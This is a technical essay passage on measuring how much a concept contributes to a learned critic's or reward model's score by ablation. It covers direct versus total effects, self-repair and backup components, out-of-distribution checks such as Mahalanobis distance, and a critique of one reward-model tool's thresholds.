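McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, applied two definitions from causal inference to this problem. Let c be the activity of the removed part, c′ its replacement, and M the activity of everything else that could respond. Written as falls in the score, the definitions are

direct effect = V(c, M) − V(c′, M)

total effect = V(c, M) − V(c′, M′),

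where M′ is what M becomes after the removal. To measure the direct effect, the investigator holds the rest of the network at its original activity. To measure the total effect, she lets it respond.

Critic A, V = 3h + t, computes its score in one step, so the two effects of removing helping are both 3. Suppose instead that a main path computes p = 3h, and that a backup with its own copy of helping, h₂, restores two thirds of any shortfall:

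V = p + ⅔ · max(0, 3h₂ − p) + t.

The two copies of helping agree in every ordinary thought, so the backup adds nothing and the scores are the same as critic A's. If the investigator sets p to 0 in the plan "help a colleague and be thanked", the backup adds 2 and the score falls from 4 to 3. The main path's direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1.

For this critic, 3 is the better answer to what helping is worth. A thought of undeserved thanks has no help in either copy, so it scores 1, which is 3 less than the plan. The total effect of 1 is correct for cutting the main path, but that cut removes helping from only one of the two places where the network represents it.

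*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes another arrangement that can produce the same two numbers. One component adds x to the score, and a later component that reads its output subtracts 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In our example, the main path could add 3h while the later component subtracts 2h and thanks adds 3t. This critic computes V = h + 3t, which also fits every training thought.

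| Contribution to the score | Backup: original plan | Backup: main path removed | Counterweight: original plan | Counterweight: main path removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main path | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Backup or counterweight | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Thanks | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1 in both cases, but with the counterweight, 1 is the right value for helping. The subtraction always applies to the main path's 3 points before they reach the score, and this agent would give anonymous help a score of 1. So the two effects alone don't show whether compensation belongs in the answer. The investigator also needs to know what the later component does when nothing has been removed.

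### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They gave a seven-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated how much its output directly raised the logit (raw score) of the model's most likely word. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

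They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller. When they removed the eighteenth attention layer, an attention layer two steps later contributed more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading word's logit also lowered it less. The model therefore had something like the backup in our table and the counterweight.

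At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect and the compensation for it were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the response there came from MLPs that subtracted less. If those MLPs were responding to a signal they always oppose, then the small total effect at that layer, like the 1 in the counterweight example, is not an artifact.

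McGrath and colleagues left open whether responsibility for the output belongs to the component that acts in the intact network or to those that compensate when it is removed. They suggested looking to theories of actual causation, which philosophers and computer scientists developed partly to handle cases where a backup would have produced the same result.

### Self-repair and rescaling

Rushing and Nanda extended the work from whole layers to single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

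They found self-repair in several families of models, including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens (words or parts of words). The repair was rarely complete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head even though the head had been helping.

Part of the repair came from rescaling rather than from backups. Before computing its logits, a language model divides its final state by a number proportional to the state's size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the state makes the state smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 20, of which a head supplies 0.5. If removing the head makes the rescaling 2% stronger, the new logit is 19.5 × 1.02 = 19.89. The logit falls by 0.11 instead of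 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda tested one head of a small model on the tokens where the head mattered most. This rescaling contributed to repair on 100% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, 98.75% when they used the mean, and 90.66% when they used activity from other text. Averaged over many layers, it made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, which they treat as a rough figure. Reward models also rescale their final state, so rescaling could hide part of a concept's contribution to a reward.

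Another part of the repair came from neurons that normally counteract a head and do so less after its removal. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. In the small model that Rushing and Nanda examined most closely, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they selected.

They first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, but the rescaling made them doubt it. They warn that many cases may be uninteresting results of pushing a network into states no input could produce. They also speculate that repair is a by-product of normal computation. If each layer acts to reduce the remaining error in a provisional answer, a later head will reduce error that an earlier head has left. Some attention heads that look like spares on one task do the same job themselves in other text, which supports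 this idea. However, heads that continue repeated sequences seem not to be repaired, which is evidence against it.

### Backups and counterweights in recent work

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found three heads that do most of the copying of the right name and eight that back them up. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

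To find such backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head both in the intact network and after removing the main heads, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method they tested that used only the intact network.

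They also prove that no score based on a component's activity and gradient in the intact network, and on the effect of removing it alone, can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In our example, removing h₂ alone changes nothing, and the usual software gives it a gradient of 0. An investigator who reads contributions from the critic without removing anything would miss h₂.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that when other components seem to start compensating for a removed one, they have usually stopped counteracting it. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually moved these neurons' activity from its value on a true statement to its value on a matched false one,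 or the reverse, instead of deleting the neurons.

As the main neurons' signal weakened, the contributions of 68 of 81 later units to the verdict changed reliably and roughly linearly. Of these 68, 52 supported the verdict more or opposed it less, and 16 did the opposite. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three settings, and those lines also predicted the units' responses at two settings in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

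This is good evidence against a backup that stays off until the loss passes some threshold, but weaker evidence against one like ours, which also responds in proportion to the loss. When the main path's output is p, our backup adds 2 − ⅔p and our counterweight adds −⅔p. The slopes are identical, but in the intact network the backup contributes 0 and the counterweight contributes −2. Ahmad and colleagues did find units that oppose the verdict in the intact network, with an example from each model. But they call any unit with a downward slope a counterweight, and the slope alone doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a backup.

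The distinction matters for GPT-2 small, where one team found that seven of the ten heads it could test followed a straight line and were counterweights by its definition. The documented backups that Gong and colleagues measured were already helping the right name before anyone removed the main heads, so as a group they were neither dormant nor opposed to it. One team measured direct contributions and the other measured total effects, which may explain part of the apparent disagreement.

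Compensation also occurs when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to a model's state on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of models, each layer partly reversed what the layer before it had added. The average cosine similarity between these additions was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If a layer adds 3 units in some direction and the next routinely removes 2, reporting a contribution of 3 would be misleading. But this mechanism can't explain the best-documented backups, because those were found in GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern.

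### Silencing and lesions in animal brains

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they silence part of a brain. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to silence the premotor cortex on one side of a mouse's brain while the mouse prepared a movement. The activity that drives that specific movement quickly recovered. It did not recover when they silenced both sides, which indicates that the intact side had supplied the missing information. A researcher who silenced only one side and looked at the movement could badly underestimate the region's part in planning it.

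A later study of eye movements, *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, also found that the opposite hemisphere compensated after one side was temporarily suppressed. According to the paper, silencing with light avoids the inflammation and tissue damage that follow a lesion, so those reactions can't be necessary for the recovery.

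Such recovery need not involve a special mechanism for damage. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* models planning as continuous error correction, in which the brain removes errors that would affect the coming movement and tolerates others. On this account, the brain treats the effect of silencing like any other large error. The model predicts that activity will then recover mainly along the directions that matter for the movement, as it did in the mice.

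Silencing can also make a region look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy and colleagues (2015) temporarily inactivated the motor cortex in rats and a region called Nif in songbirds. The rats' learned movements and the birds' songs deteriorated severely, although both skills recover on their own after permanent lesions of the same regions. In the birds, silencing Nif disrupted the activity of HVC, a downstream region that controls song. After a permanent lesion, HVC's activity returned to normal within days, and the song recovered with it.

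The total effect of silencing Nif therefore included damage to a region that could do its job without Nif after adjusting. The mismatch penalty in critic B has a similar effect. Critic B's score is V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)², and removing help lowers it by 7 points, 5 of which come from the penalty.

Waiting for a system to settle does not always work, because recovery after a lesion can also mean that other regions have learned a new role. The parallel recovery of HVC makes this less likely for the birds, but it is a serious problem for an agent whose desires change with every reward. If the investigator removes a concept for a week before measuring the score, the critic may have learned to value something else by then.

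### When the world model infers the concept back

A feedforward network, such as a reward model scoring one answer, runs each layer once. The world model in a brain-like agent is recurrent, so it keeps updating a thought and uses each part to predict the others. If helping and being thanked have always occurred together, and the help is removed from a plan but the thanks remain, the world model may predict the help from the thanks and put it back before the critic's score is recorded.

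In a simple example, any concept that the investigator isn't holding fixed moves halfway towards the other's current value at each update. She sets help (h) to 0 in the plan (1, 1), then either holds thanks at 1 and releases help, or holds help at 0 and releases thanks. The table shows the fall in score after each update, which is the value she would credit to helping.

| Updates after the removal | A, help released | B, help released | A, thanks released | B, thanks released |
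|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 3.75 | 3.81 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 3.88 | 3.83 |
| Many | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If she releases help, the world model restores the original plan and helping appears worthless, as with conditional replacement. If she holds help off and releases thanks, the thanks fade, leaving the coherent alternative, a plan with neither. If she releases both, each moves to 0.5 after one update, and both critics then give a credit of 2. She must hold both concepts to keep the values of 3 and 7 that zero replacement gave.

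The world model produces all of these changes through the same process that ordinarily keeps a thought consistent, so the response is a real property of the agent even though it undoes the experiment. To measure how the critic responds to the absence of help, an investigator has to keep help off at every update until she has recorded the score. She also has to say whether she let the thanks change.

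The timing could affect what the agent does as well as what she measures. Critic B scores the plan at −3 immediately after the removal. In Byrnes's account, a thought with negative valence tends to disappear, so the agent might drop the plan before its world model could restore the help. With critic A, the score falls only to 1, so the agent might keep the plan long enough for its world model to restore the help, and a slightly later measurement might find no effect.

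The mouse experiments are the nearest evidence for this kind of recovery, but there the other hemisphere helped rebuild the missing activity. They don't show that a brain will infer one removed concept from another. Language models can recover from corrupted text, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a method that could help locate such an inference. It makes selected attention heads weight the current and all earlier positions equally, so the heads still pass on information but can't select it by content. If doing this to some heads prevented a removed concept from coming back, those heads would probably be among the ones the model uses to infer it.

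### Which effect to report

The total effect is the right measure for predicting the result of an intervention that someone intends to make. A developer who wants an agent to stop valuing help might plan to delete the main path in our backup example. From the total effect of 1, she would correctly predict that most of the motive would survive, whereas the direct effect of 3 would lead her to expect it to be gone.

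Li and Janson also count compensation when they measure a component's importance, because they let the network's other parts respond to its removal. If a backup lets the network perform nearly as well, the main component is unimportant by this definition, even if it alone produced the result in the original run.

The direct effect is better for describing how the critic computed a particular score. When the critic's last step adds up separate terms, the direct effect is what one component contributed to that sum. But a component with a direct effect of 0 can still matter. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers had almost no direct effect but large total effects, because later layers depended on their output.

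A plan can have the same structure. Suppose the critic is V = 4t and the world model predicts thanks because the plan includes help. Removing help while holding thanks fixed leaves the score at 4, so the direct effect of helping is 0. If the world model can respond to the removal, it no longer predicts thanks and the score falls to 0, so the total effect is 4. The direct effect shows that the agent doesn't value help for its own sake, and the total effect shows that it uses help to get thanks, which it does value. Both numbers are useful for answering the investigator's original question about motives, and neither can replace the other.

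The gap between the direct and total effects is therefore a poor measure of compensation when part of a concept's influence passes through other concepts. If removing help loses 3 points directly and 1 more because thanks is lost too, while a backup restores 2, the total effect is a loss of 2 points. The gap is then 1 point, which is only half of what the backup restored.

### Telling redundancy from an accident of the intervention

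Joint removal is the most informative test when the investigator suspects that a concept has more than one carrier. In our backup example, removing the main path lowers the score by 1 point and removing the second copy of helping doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 3. A joint drop larger than the sum of the separate drops is a sign of redundancy. With Critic B, removing either help or thanks alone lowers the score by 7, but removing both lowers it by only 4, because the mismatch disappears. A joint drop well below the sum suggests that the single removals created a conflict.

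The sign is not conclusive, because removing more parts can also push a network further from familiar states. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated their search after removing other sets of three heads, chosen to match the main heads in depth and in how much their removal disrupted the output. Removing these sets revealed the documented backups no better than chance. The backups therefore seem to respond to the loss of the main heads rather than to disruption in general.

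Freezing later components at their original outputs shows which ones compensate for a removal. After removing the main heads, Gong and colleagues froze the documented backups, and the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that their own method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90. They also froze the rescaling, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling had not created it. If the growth had disappeared, that would have suggested it was an artifact of the intervention.

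However, the frozen outputs come from a run that still contained the concept. Using them in a run without it can create a new mismatch, just as holding thanks at 1 does when help is 0. Freezing shows which route a response takes but not whether training produced the response.

An investigator can check how far the response depends on her intervention by repeating it with replacements closer to natural activity. Ahmad and colleagues note that setting a neuron to zero or its mean changes its signal by a different amount for each input, and may push it beyond the value it would have on the opposite kind of statement. In the settings they used to fit and check their straight lines, the neuron stayed between its two natural values, and the later units still responded. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the later units' response in the cases they checked. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of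 a head's direct effect, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the interventions also differed. Replacing a whole head with unrelated activity usually shrinks the state, while moving a neuron towards its value on a matched statement need not.

Even when one neuron is given natural values, the network may not be in a natural state, because the rest of it still reflects the original input. Saved copies of a model from different stages of training provide separate evidence. In one of the models Patrawala and colleagues examined, the opposition between neighbouring layers was absent 5% of the way through training, began to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one attention head grew steadily during further training on the task about Mary and John, before its behaviour shifted.

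These changes show that training shapes how a network compensates, but not that it rewards compensation. Nobody removes heads from a language model while it learns. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, because their model was trained without it. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would make backups useful, but they had no direct evidence. For reward models, Nadaf suggests that redundant paths explain why removal and attribution give different results, which joint removal could test directly.

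## How far a critic can be trusted on unfamiliar states

Many objections to crude removal depend on how the critic scores one state, thanks without help (0, 1). Crude removal is tolerable if critics usually give sensible scores to states absent from their training data. Otherwise, alternatives that take more work may be justified.

A critic can score an unfamiliar state sensibly in two senses. The first is that its score accurately forecasts reward, which researchers can check against the reward that follows. Most of the evidence concerns this sense. The second, which matters to an investigator studying motives, is that the edited state gets the same score as the thought the agent would form if it really considered undeserved thanks. That thought would probably include other concepts, such as the colleague who did the work, which an edit to the original plan leaves out.

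### Overvalued actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. Its critic scores each action in each state. Training moves each score towards the immediate reward plus the highest score the critic gives to any action in the next state, and that action may be missing from the record.

Suppose ten actions are equally good and the record contains only one of them. If the critic's scores for the other nine have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of those nine scores is about 1.5 points too high on average. Learning then copies the error into the score of the previous state.

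In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) used the term extrapolation error for a critic's misjudgment of state-action pairs missing from its training data. They trained one agent that collected its own data and a second agent only on the data the first one collected. The second did worse even when both learned from the same data at the same time. To reduce the error, they restricted the agent to actions similar to those in the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) changed the critic instead in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adding a training penalty that lowers its scores for actions outside the data relative to those in it.

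These results show that learned critics can be badly wrong about unfamiliar actions, but their estimates err on the high side because learning selects the highest score. An investigator who sets a concept to 0 isn't selecting for high scores, so the critic's estimate could be too high or too low. Selection occurs again when an agent searches for its best plan, or when an investigator searches for the direction with the largest effect.

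Removal also gives the critic no chance to correct its score for the ablated plan. An agent that can still explore will eventually try an action it overvalues and learn from the result, but no agent carries out an ablated plan.

### Pessimism and bias in reward models

Language-model developers face a similar problem when a chatbot learns to exploit errors in its reward model. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe a natural remedy called pessimism, which lowers the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. But they argue that a standard reward model, which returns a single number, gives no principled measure of its uncertainty, so they propose models that return a probability distribution over rewards.

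Pessimism may protect a chatbot's training, but it would distort attribution by removal. If the additive critic V = 2h + 2t deducted 5 points from every state that did not occur in training, it would score (0, 1) at −3, as critic B (V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)²) does. Removal would then credit helping with 7 points, 5 of which come from the deduction. If a model returns a distribution, the investigator could record the average reward before any deduction. But a penalty like Kumar and colleagues' is part of the critic's weights, so she can't easily separate it.

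Reward models also make systematic errors on ordinary text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. It found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. It also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and the order of answers.

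Those tests used complete answers, so they don't measure how a reward model responds to an edited internal state. They do show a limit of using familiar replacements. An investigator who compares two natural answers avoids unfamiliar states, but the reward model may still favour one answer for its length.

### The critic's estimate and the agent's return

The earlier grid example showed that a critic's estimate with a feature hidden can differ from what the agent would earn without that feature. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) argues that earlier work with Shapley values often confused such predictions with outcomes and never explained outcomes.

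Suppose the agent can either help a colleague and be thanked, for a reward of 4, or accept thanks for someone else's work, for a reward of −3. The second option is new to it. If we hide the concept of helping, both plans look like "be thanked", which the critic estimates at 4, its average over familiar thoughts. But an agent that couldn't represent helping would have no reason to prefer either plan, and if it chose at random, it would earn 0.5 on average. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the estimate about how much the agent depends on the concept when it acts.

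### Editing the game to test an explanation

Researchers can test an attribution by deriving a prediction from it and changing the situation to see whether it holds. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a network. People who study game-playing agents often infer a strategy from these maps. Atrey and colleagues reviewed this practice and found that the explanations were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective.

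"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" evaluates three types of saliency map on Atari games. It treats an explanation drawn from a map as a hypothesis about the game and tests it counterfactually, by editing the game's state. For example, if a map seems to show that an agent is tracking an enemy, moving the enemy should change what the agent does. The paper concludes that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

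Editing a game's state has an advantage over editing pixels or internal activity, because the agent receives a complete screen with whole objects in it. The screen may still show an arrangement that never came up in play. The study also tested maps, and it doesn't show how accurately a critic scores unfamiliar positions.

The same approach would work for the plan about the colleague. For critic A (V = 3h + t), the credits predict that the agent would rather help anonymously than accept undeserved thanks. An investigator could offer the agent that choice. If it took the undeserved thanks, either the attribution was wrong or the edited plan left out something the real choice contained.

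### Measuring distance from familiar activity

An investigator can't test every attribution on the agent's behaviour, so she may want a warning from the activity itself. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the edited activity, μ is the average natural activity and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. With a single unit, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, a combination counts as distant if it breaks a pattern the units usually follow.

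In the earlier training set, one thought in ten contains only one of help and thanks. Help and thanks each have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.2.

| State (h, t) | Share of training thoughts | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45% | 1.05 |
| (0, 1) | 5% | 3.16 |
| (0.5, 1) | none | 1.67 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | none | 0 |

The measure rates (0, 1) as unusual. But it rates both half-help states as more typical, although neither ever occurs, because it uses only averages and covariances, which don't capture the fact that helping is always 0 or 1. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, from pytorch-ood, a software library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, describes a version with a separate centre for each class of input. With centres at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the state halfway between them would no longer have a distance of 0.

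If help and thanks always occur together, h − t has no variance and the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small number to each variance. Adding 0.01 gives (0, 1) a distance of about 7, and adding 0.0001 gives it a distance of about 71, so the distance depends mostly on the number added.

Grant and colleagues used several measures based only on nearby natural states. One is the distance from the edited state to a flat surface fitted through its nearest natural states. Another is the error left after rebuilding the edited state as a weighted combination of its neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. Neither assumes a single bell-shaped distribution, but the second can miss a state that is far from the natural ones if it lies on a line through them. For example, (2, 2) equals twice (1, 1) minus (0, 0), so its rebuilding error is zero even though no plan contains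 twice the full amount of help. This could matter in practice, since Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's activity by as much as 15.

Any detector also depends on its sample of normal activity. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes attempts to detect anomalous behaviour from a language model's activations. The researchers replaced their test names with varied sets of "Alice-like" and "Bob-like" names, and made sure that the Alice-like names in the trusted sample did not reappear in the test. This made detection harder on some datasets. A detector fitted to a few similar plans may likewise work less well on ordinary plans of other kinds.

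### The rule in reward-lens

Nadaf's software for reward models, reward-lens, checks whether activation patching has produced unusual activity in a component. It calculates the mean and covariance of each component's activity on ordinary answers, then measures the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activity. It flags a distance above 2. If a flagged patch changes the reward by at least a tenth of the original gap between the preferred and rejected answers, the software classifies it as "pernicious", meaning that it may have activated an unrelated circuit. Otherwise, it classifies the patch as "harmless".

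The threshold of 2 makes sense for one or two dimensions, but a component's output in Skywork, one of the models Nadaf studied, has 4,096. For any distribution, the average squared distance, D², equals the number of dimensions. If the distribution is a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all natural states have a distance between 62 and 66. Nadaf's formula does not divide the distance by √4096 = 64, and the package description doesn't mention this correction. If the code follows the formula, it will flag practically every natural state.

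Dividing by 64 would bring the typical distance down to 1, but a threshold of 2 would then be far too high. Suppose an edit moves one concept 20 standard deviations from the value that the rest of the activity predicts. This adds 400 to a D² of about 4,095, which gives a distance of 67, or 1.05 after the division. Even an edit this extreme would fall well below the threshold, because the other 4,095 dimensions, all ordinary, make up most of the distance.

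The investigator can avoid this by measuring the concept separately. D² equals the squared distance for the rest of the activity plus z², where z is the concept's actual value minus the value predicted from the rest, in standard deviations. At (0, 1) in the table above, thanks predicts a helping value of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so z = −3 and D² = 1 + 9 = 10. Reporting z shows how unusual the concept's value is, regardless of the number of dimensions. A large z doesn't prove harm, because the critic's output may not depend on the discrepancy.

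The covariance is also hard to estimate. With one activity vector per answer, Nadaf's pairs would give about 1,390 vectors for each model, too few to determine a covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions, so the calculation needs a fix like the one above.

The more basic problem is that the software compares a component only with its own past activity, and a better threshold would not fix this. Activity from the rejected answer is normal for the component and can conflict only with the rest of the network, just as h = 0 is unusual only when t = 1. A check on later layers would be more likely to find the conflict, because those layers receive both the patched activity and everything else.

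Grant and colleagues give a small example in which checking units one at a time fails. A network computes y = x₁ − x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₄, and x₁ always equals x₂ in natural states, so the two cancel. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only x₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and flips y to −1, even though every unit has a value that occurs naturally and x₂ has no net effect in any natural state. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

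### Why effect size can't identify a spurious effect

The second half of the rule judges whether a patch is harmful by the size of its effect. The table shows this test applied to setting helping to 0. The original gap between the plan and the empty thought is 4, so the cut-off is 0.4. The distance check would flag (0, 1) for every critic, because the distance doesn't depend on the critic.

| Critic | Fall in score | Classification |
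|---|---|---|
| A: V = 3h + t | 3 | pernicious |
| B: V = 2h + 2t − 5(h − t)² | 7 | pernicious |
| V = 4h | 4 | pernicious |
| V = 4t | 0 | harmless |
| V = 2h + 2t + 2(h − t)² | 0 | harmless |

The rule treats critic A's 3 points and critic B's 7 alike, although critic A has no mismatch term. It also classifies the effect as pernicious for V = 4h, an agent that cares only about helping. For the last critic, however, removing help lowers the value by 2 points and the mismatch raises it by 2, so the rule classifies the edit as harmless even though an artifact has hidden a real loss.

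If the software flags every state for distance, it classifies components by effect size alone and so labels every important one pernicious. It also gives each experiment a reliability score, which is 1 minus the share of components labeled pernicious, and warns about scores below 0.7. With 64 components, 20 large effects are enough to trigger the warning, even if the reward model really uses those 20 components.

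Nadaf describes the two categories as plausible interpretations and the check as only a partial remedy. He reports no results from the check, so nobody has shown how often it is right. The check puts into practice the work of Grant and colleagues, who say they have no principled method for identifying harmful divergence for every kind of claim.

A more precise test has been suggested for cases where only changes in the behavioral null-space count as harmless. The investigator finds the natural states nearest to the edited state, then projects the edited state onto the main directions in which those natural states vary. The difference between the edited state and its projection is the unfamiliar part, which she tests for an effect on the output.

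For the two original training thoughts, the natural direction is the line h = t. Projecting the edited state (0, 1) onto this line gives (0.5, 0.5), which splits the drop in score into two steps.

| Critic | Fall from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) | Fall from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| V = 4h | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| V = 4t | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The projection separates out critic B's 5 points, which the effect-size rule could not do. But the first step is the same for all four critics, so only the unfamiliar step distinguishes their motives. An investigator who discarded that step would lose both the 5 points and the difference between an agent that wants to help and one that wants thanks. Detecting an unfamiliar state shows which part of the result needs other evidence, but not whether that part is false.

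### Disagreement among several critics

A more direct way to check whether the data determine a score is to train several critics on the same data and compare their scores. TheScores will be similar for familiar thoughts. If they differ widely for (0, 1), the score for that state depends on something other than the training data.

Agreement among critics is harder to interpret. When additive critics start with random weights, training never changes the difference between each critic's two weights. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the trained critics score (0, 1) at 2, give or take 0.07. Critics A and B fit the same data but score that state at 1 and −3, so the narrow spread comes from the shared formula and the small starting weights.

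The two reward models Nadaf tested show how critics can agree on many cases and conflict on others. On a set of diagnostic pairs, Skywork scored the preferred answer higher in 93.5% of cases and ArmoRM in 94.2%. When Nadaf rewrote hedged answers in an authoritative tone, Skywork's scores fell (standardised effect −2.08) and ArmoRM's rose (2.40). The rewriting test used only two pairs of answers, so its result is only suggestive. The two models also differ in design, so their disagreement may have causes other than ambiguous data.

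Comparing the effect of an internal edit across networks is harder than comparing their scores for text, because two separately trained networks don't store the concept of helping in the same place, so an investigator can't make the same edit in both. She could make the same edit if she trained several critics on one shared world model, but their disagreement would reflect what the training data left undetermined. The agent acts on only one critic, whose output for (0, 1) may be perfectly definite.

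### Random removals as a control

An investigator can also compare removing the concept with making random changes of the same size to the state. If the random changes lower the score by about as much, the drop may have little to do with the concept. Gong and colleagues used similar reasoning when they removed matched sets of attention heads from GPT-2 small.

Setting helping to 0 moves the plan a distance of 1 from (1, 1) and lowers the score by 3 points for critic A and 7 for critic B. Random moves of the same length serve as a control. For critic A, they leave the score unchanged on average, and only about 10% lower it by 3 points or more. For critic B, they lower the score by 5 points on average, and about 39% lower it by 7 points or more, so a fall of 7 is unremarkable. Subtracting the average fall leaves 3 points for critic A and 2 for critic B, the same credits as the gradient gives.

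The subtraction works because critic B's mismatch penalty is as large for the removal as it is for an average random move. The subtraction would not help with the interacting critic in the opening section, V = 4h + 6t − 12h(1 − t). Random moves of length 1 around (1, 1) leave that critic's score unchanged on average, so the credit for thanks stays at 18.

A random control is also easy to pass in a large network. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, so a random direction barely affects a linear reward. Nadaf's agreement direction in Skywork has a cosine of 0.340 with the reward weights, about 22 times as large, and the cosine for his hedging direction is about 16 times as large. Both would easily pass the control, despite the earlier doubts about what they represent. Passing can show that a direction matters to the reward model, but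 not that it represents the concept it is labeled with.

A random change of the same length as the removal may still carry the state further from familiar activity. Natural activity usually varies a lot in some directions and very little in others, and a random direction mixes them all. A fair control should therefore match the removal in Mahalanobis distance as well as length. The experimenter could also draw the direction from differences between natural states, which follow the directions in which activity normally varies.

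### Reporting an attribution

None of these checks can certify an attribution alone, but together they let a reader judge how much of it depends on unfamiliar states. An investigator who reports a concept's credit could take the following steps:

1. State the question, the replacement value, and which parts of the system she held fixed or allowed to respond.
2. Give the scores before and after removal along with the usual range of scores. A score outside that range needs an explanation.
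3. Report how unusual the concept's new value is given the rest of the plan, as a percentile among natural states that she did not use to fit the detector. Repeat the check on later layers.
4. Show the full spread of effects from random changes of matched length and distance.
5. Calculate the credit with a second replacement and with the gradient, and report any disagreement instead of choosing one figure.
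6. If several critics share the same world model, report how widely their scores for the edited state vary.
7. Derive a prediction about the agent's behaviour that could turn out to be false, and test it if possible.

For the plan about the colleague, the main figures would be as follows.

| Result of setting helping to 0 | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 4 and 1 | 4 and −3 |
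| Range of scores in training | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Credit from removal | 3 | 7 |
| Credit from the gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Average fall after random moves of equal length | 0 | 5 |

Critic A's credit of 3 is consistent across the checks, so the investigator can report it as a description of that critic, though a different figure would also have fit the training data. For critic B, she should report both 7 and 2 and explain that the difference is a penalty for a combination the agent never encountered in training. To find out whether that penalty would affect the agent's choices, she would have to offer the agent thanks it had not earned.
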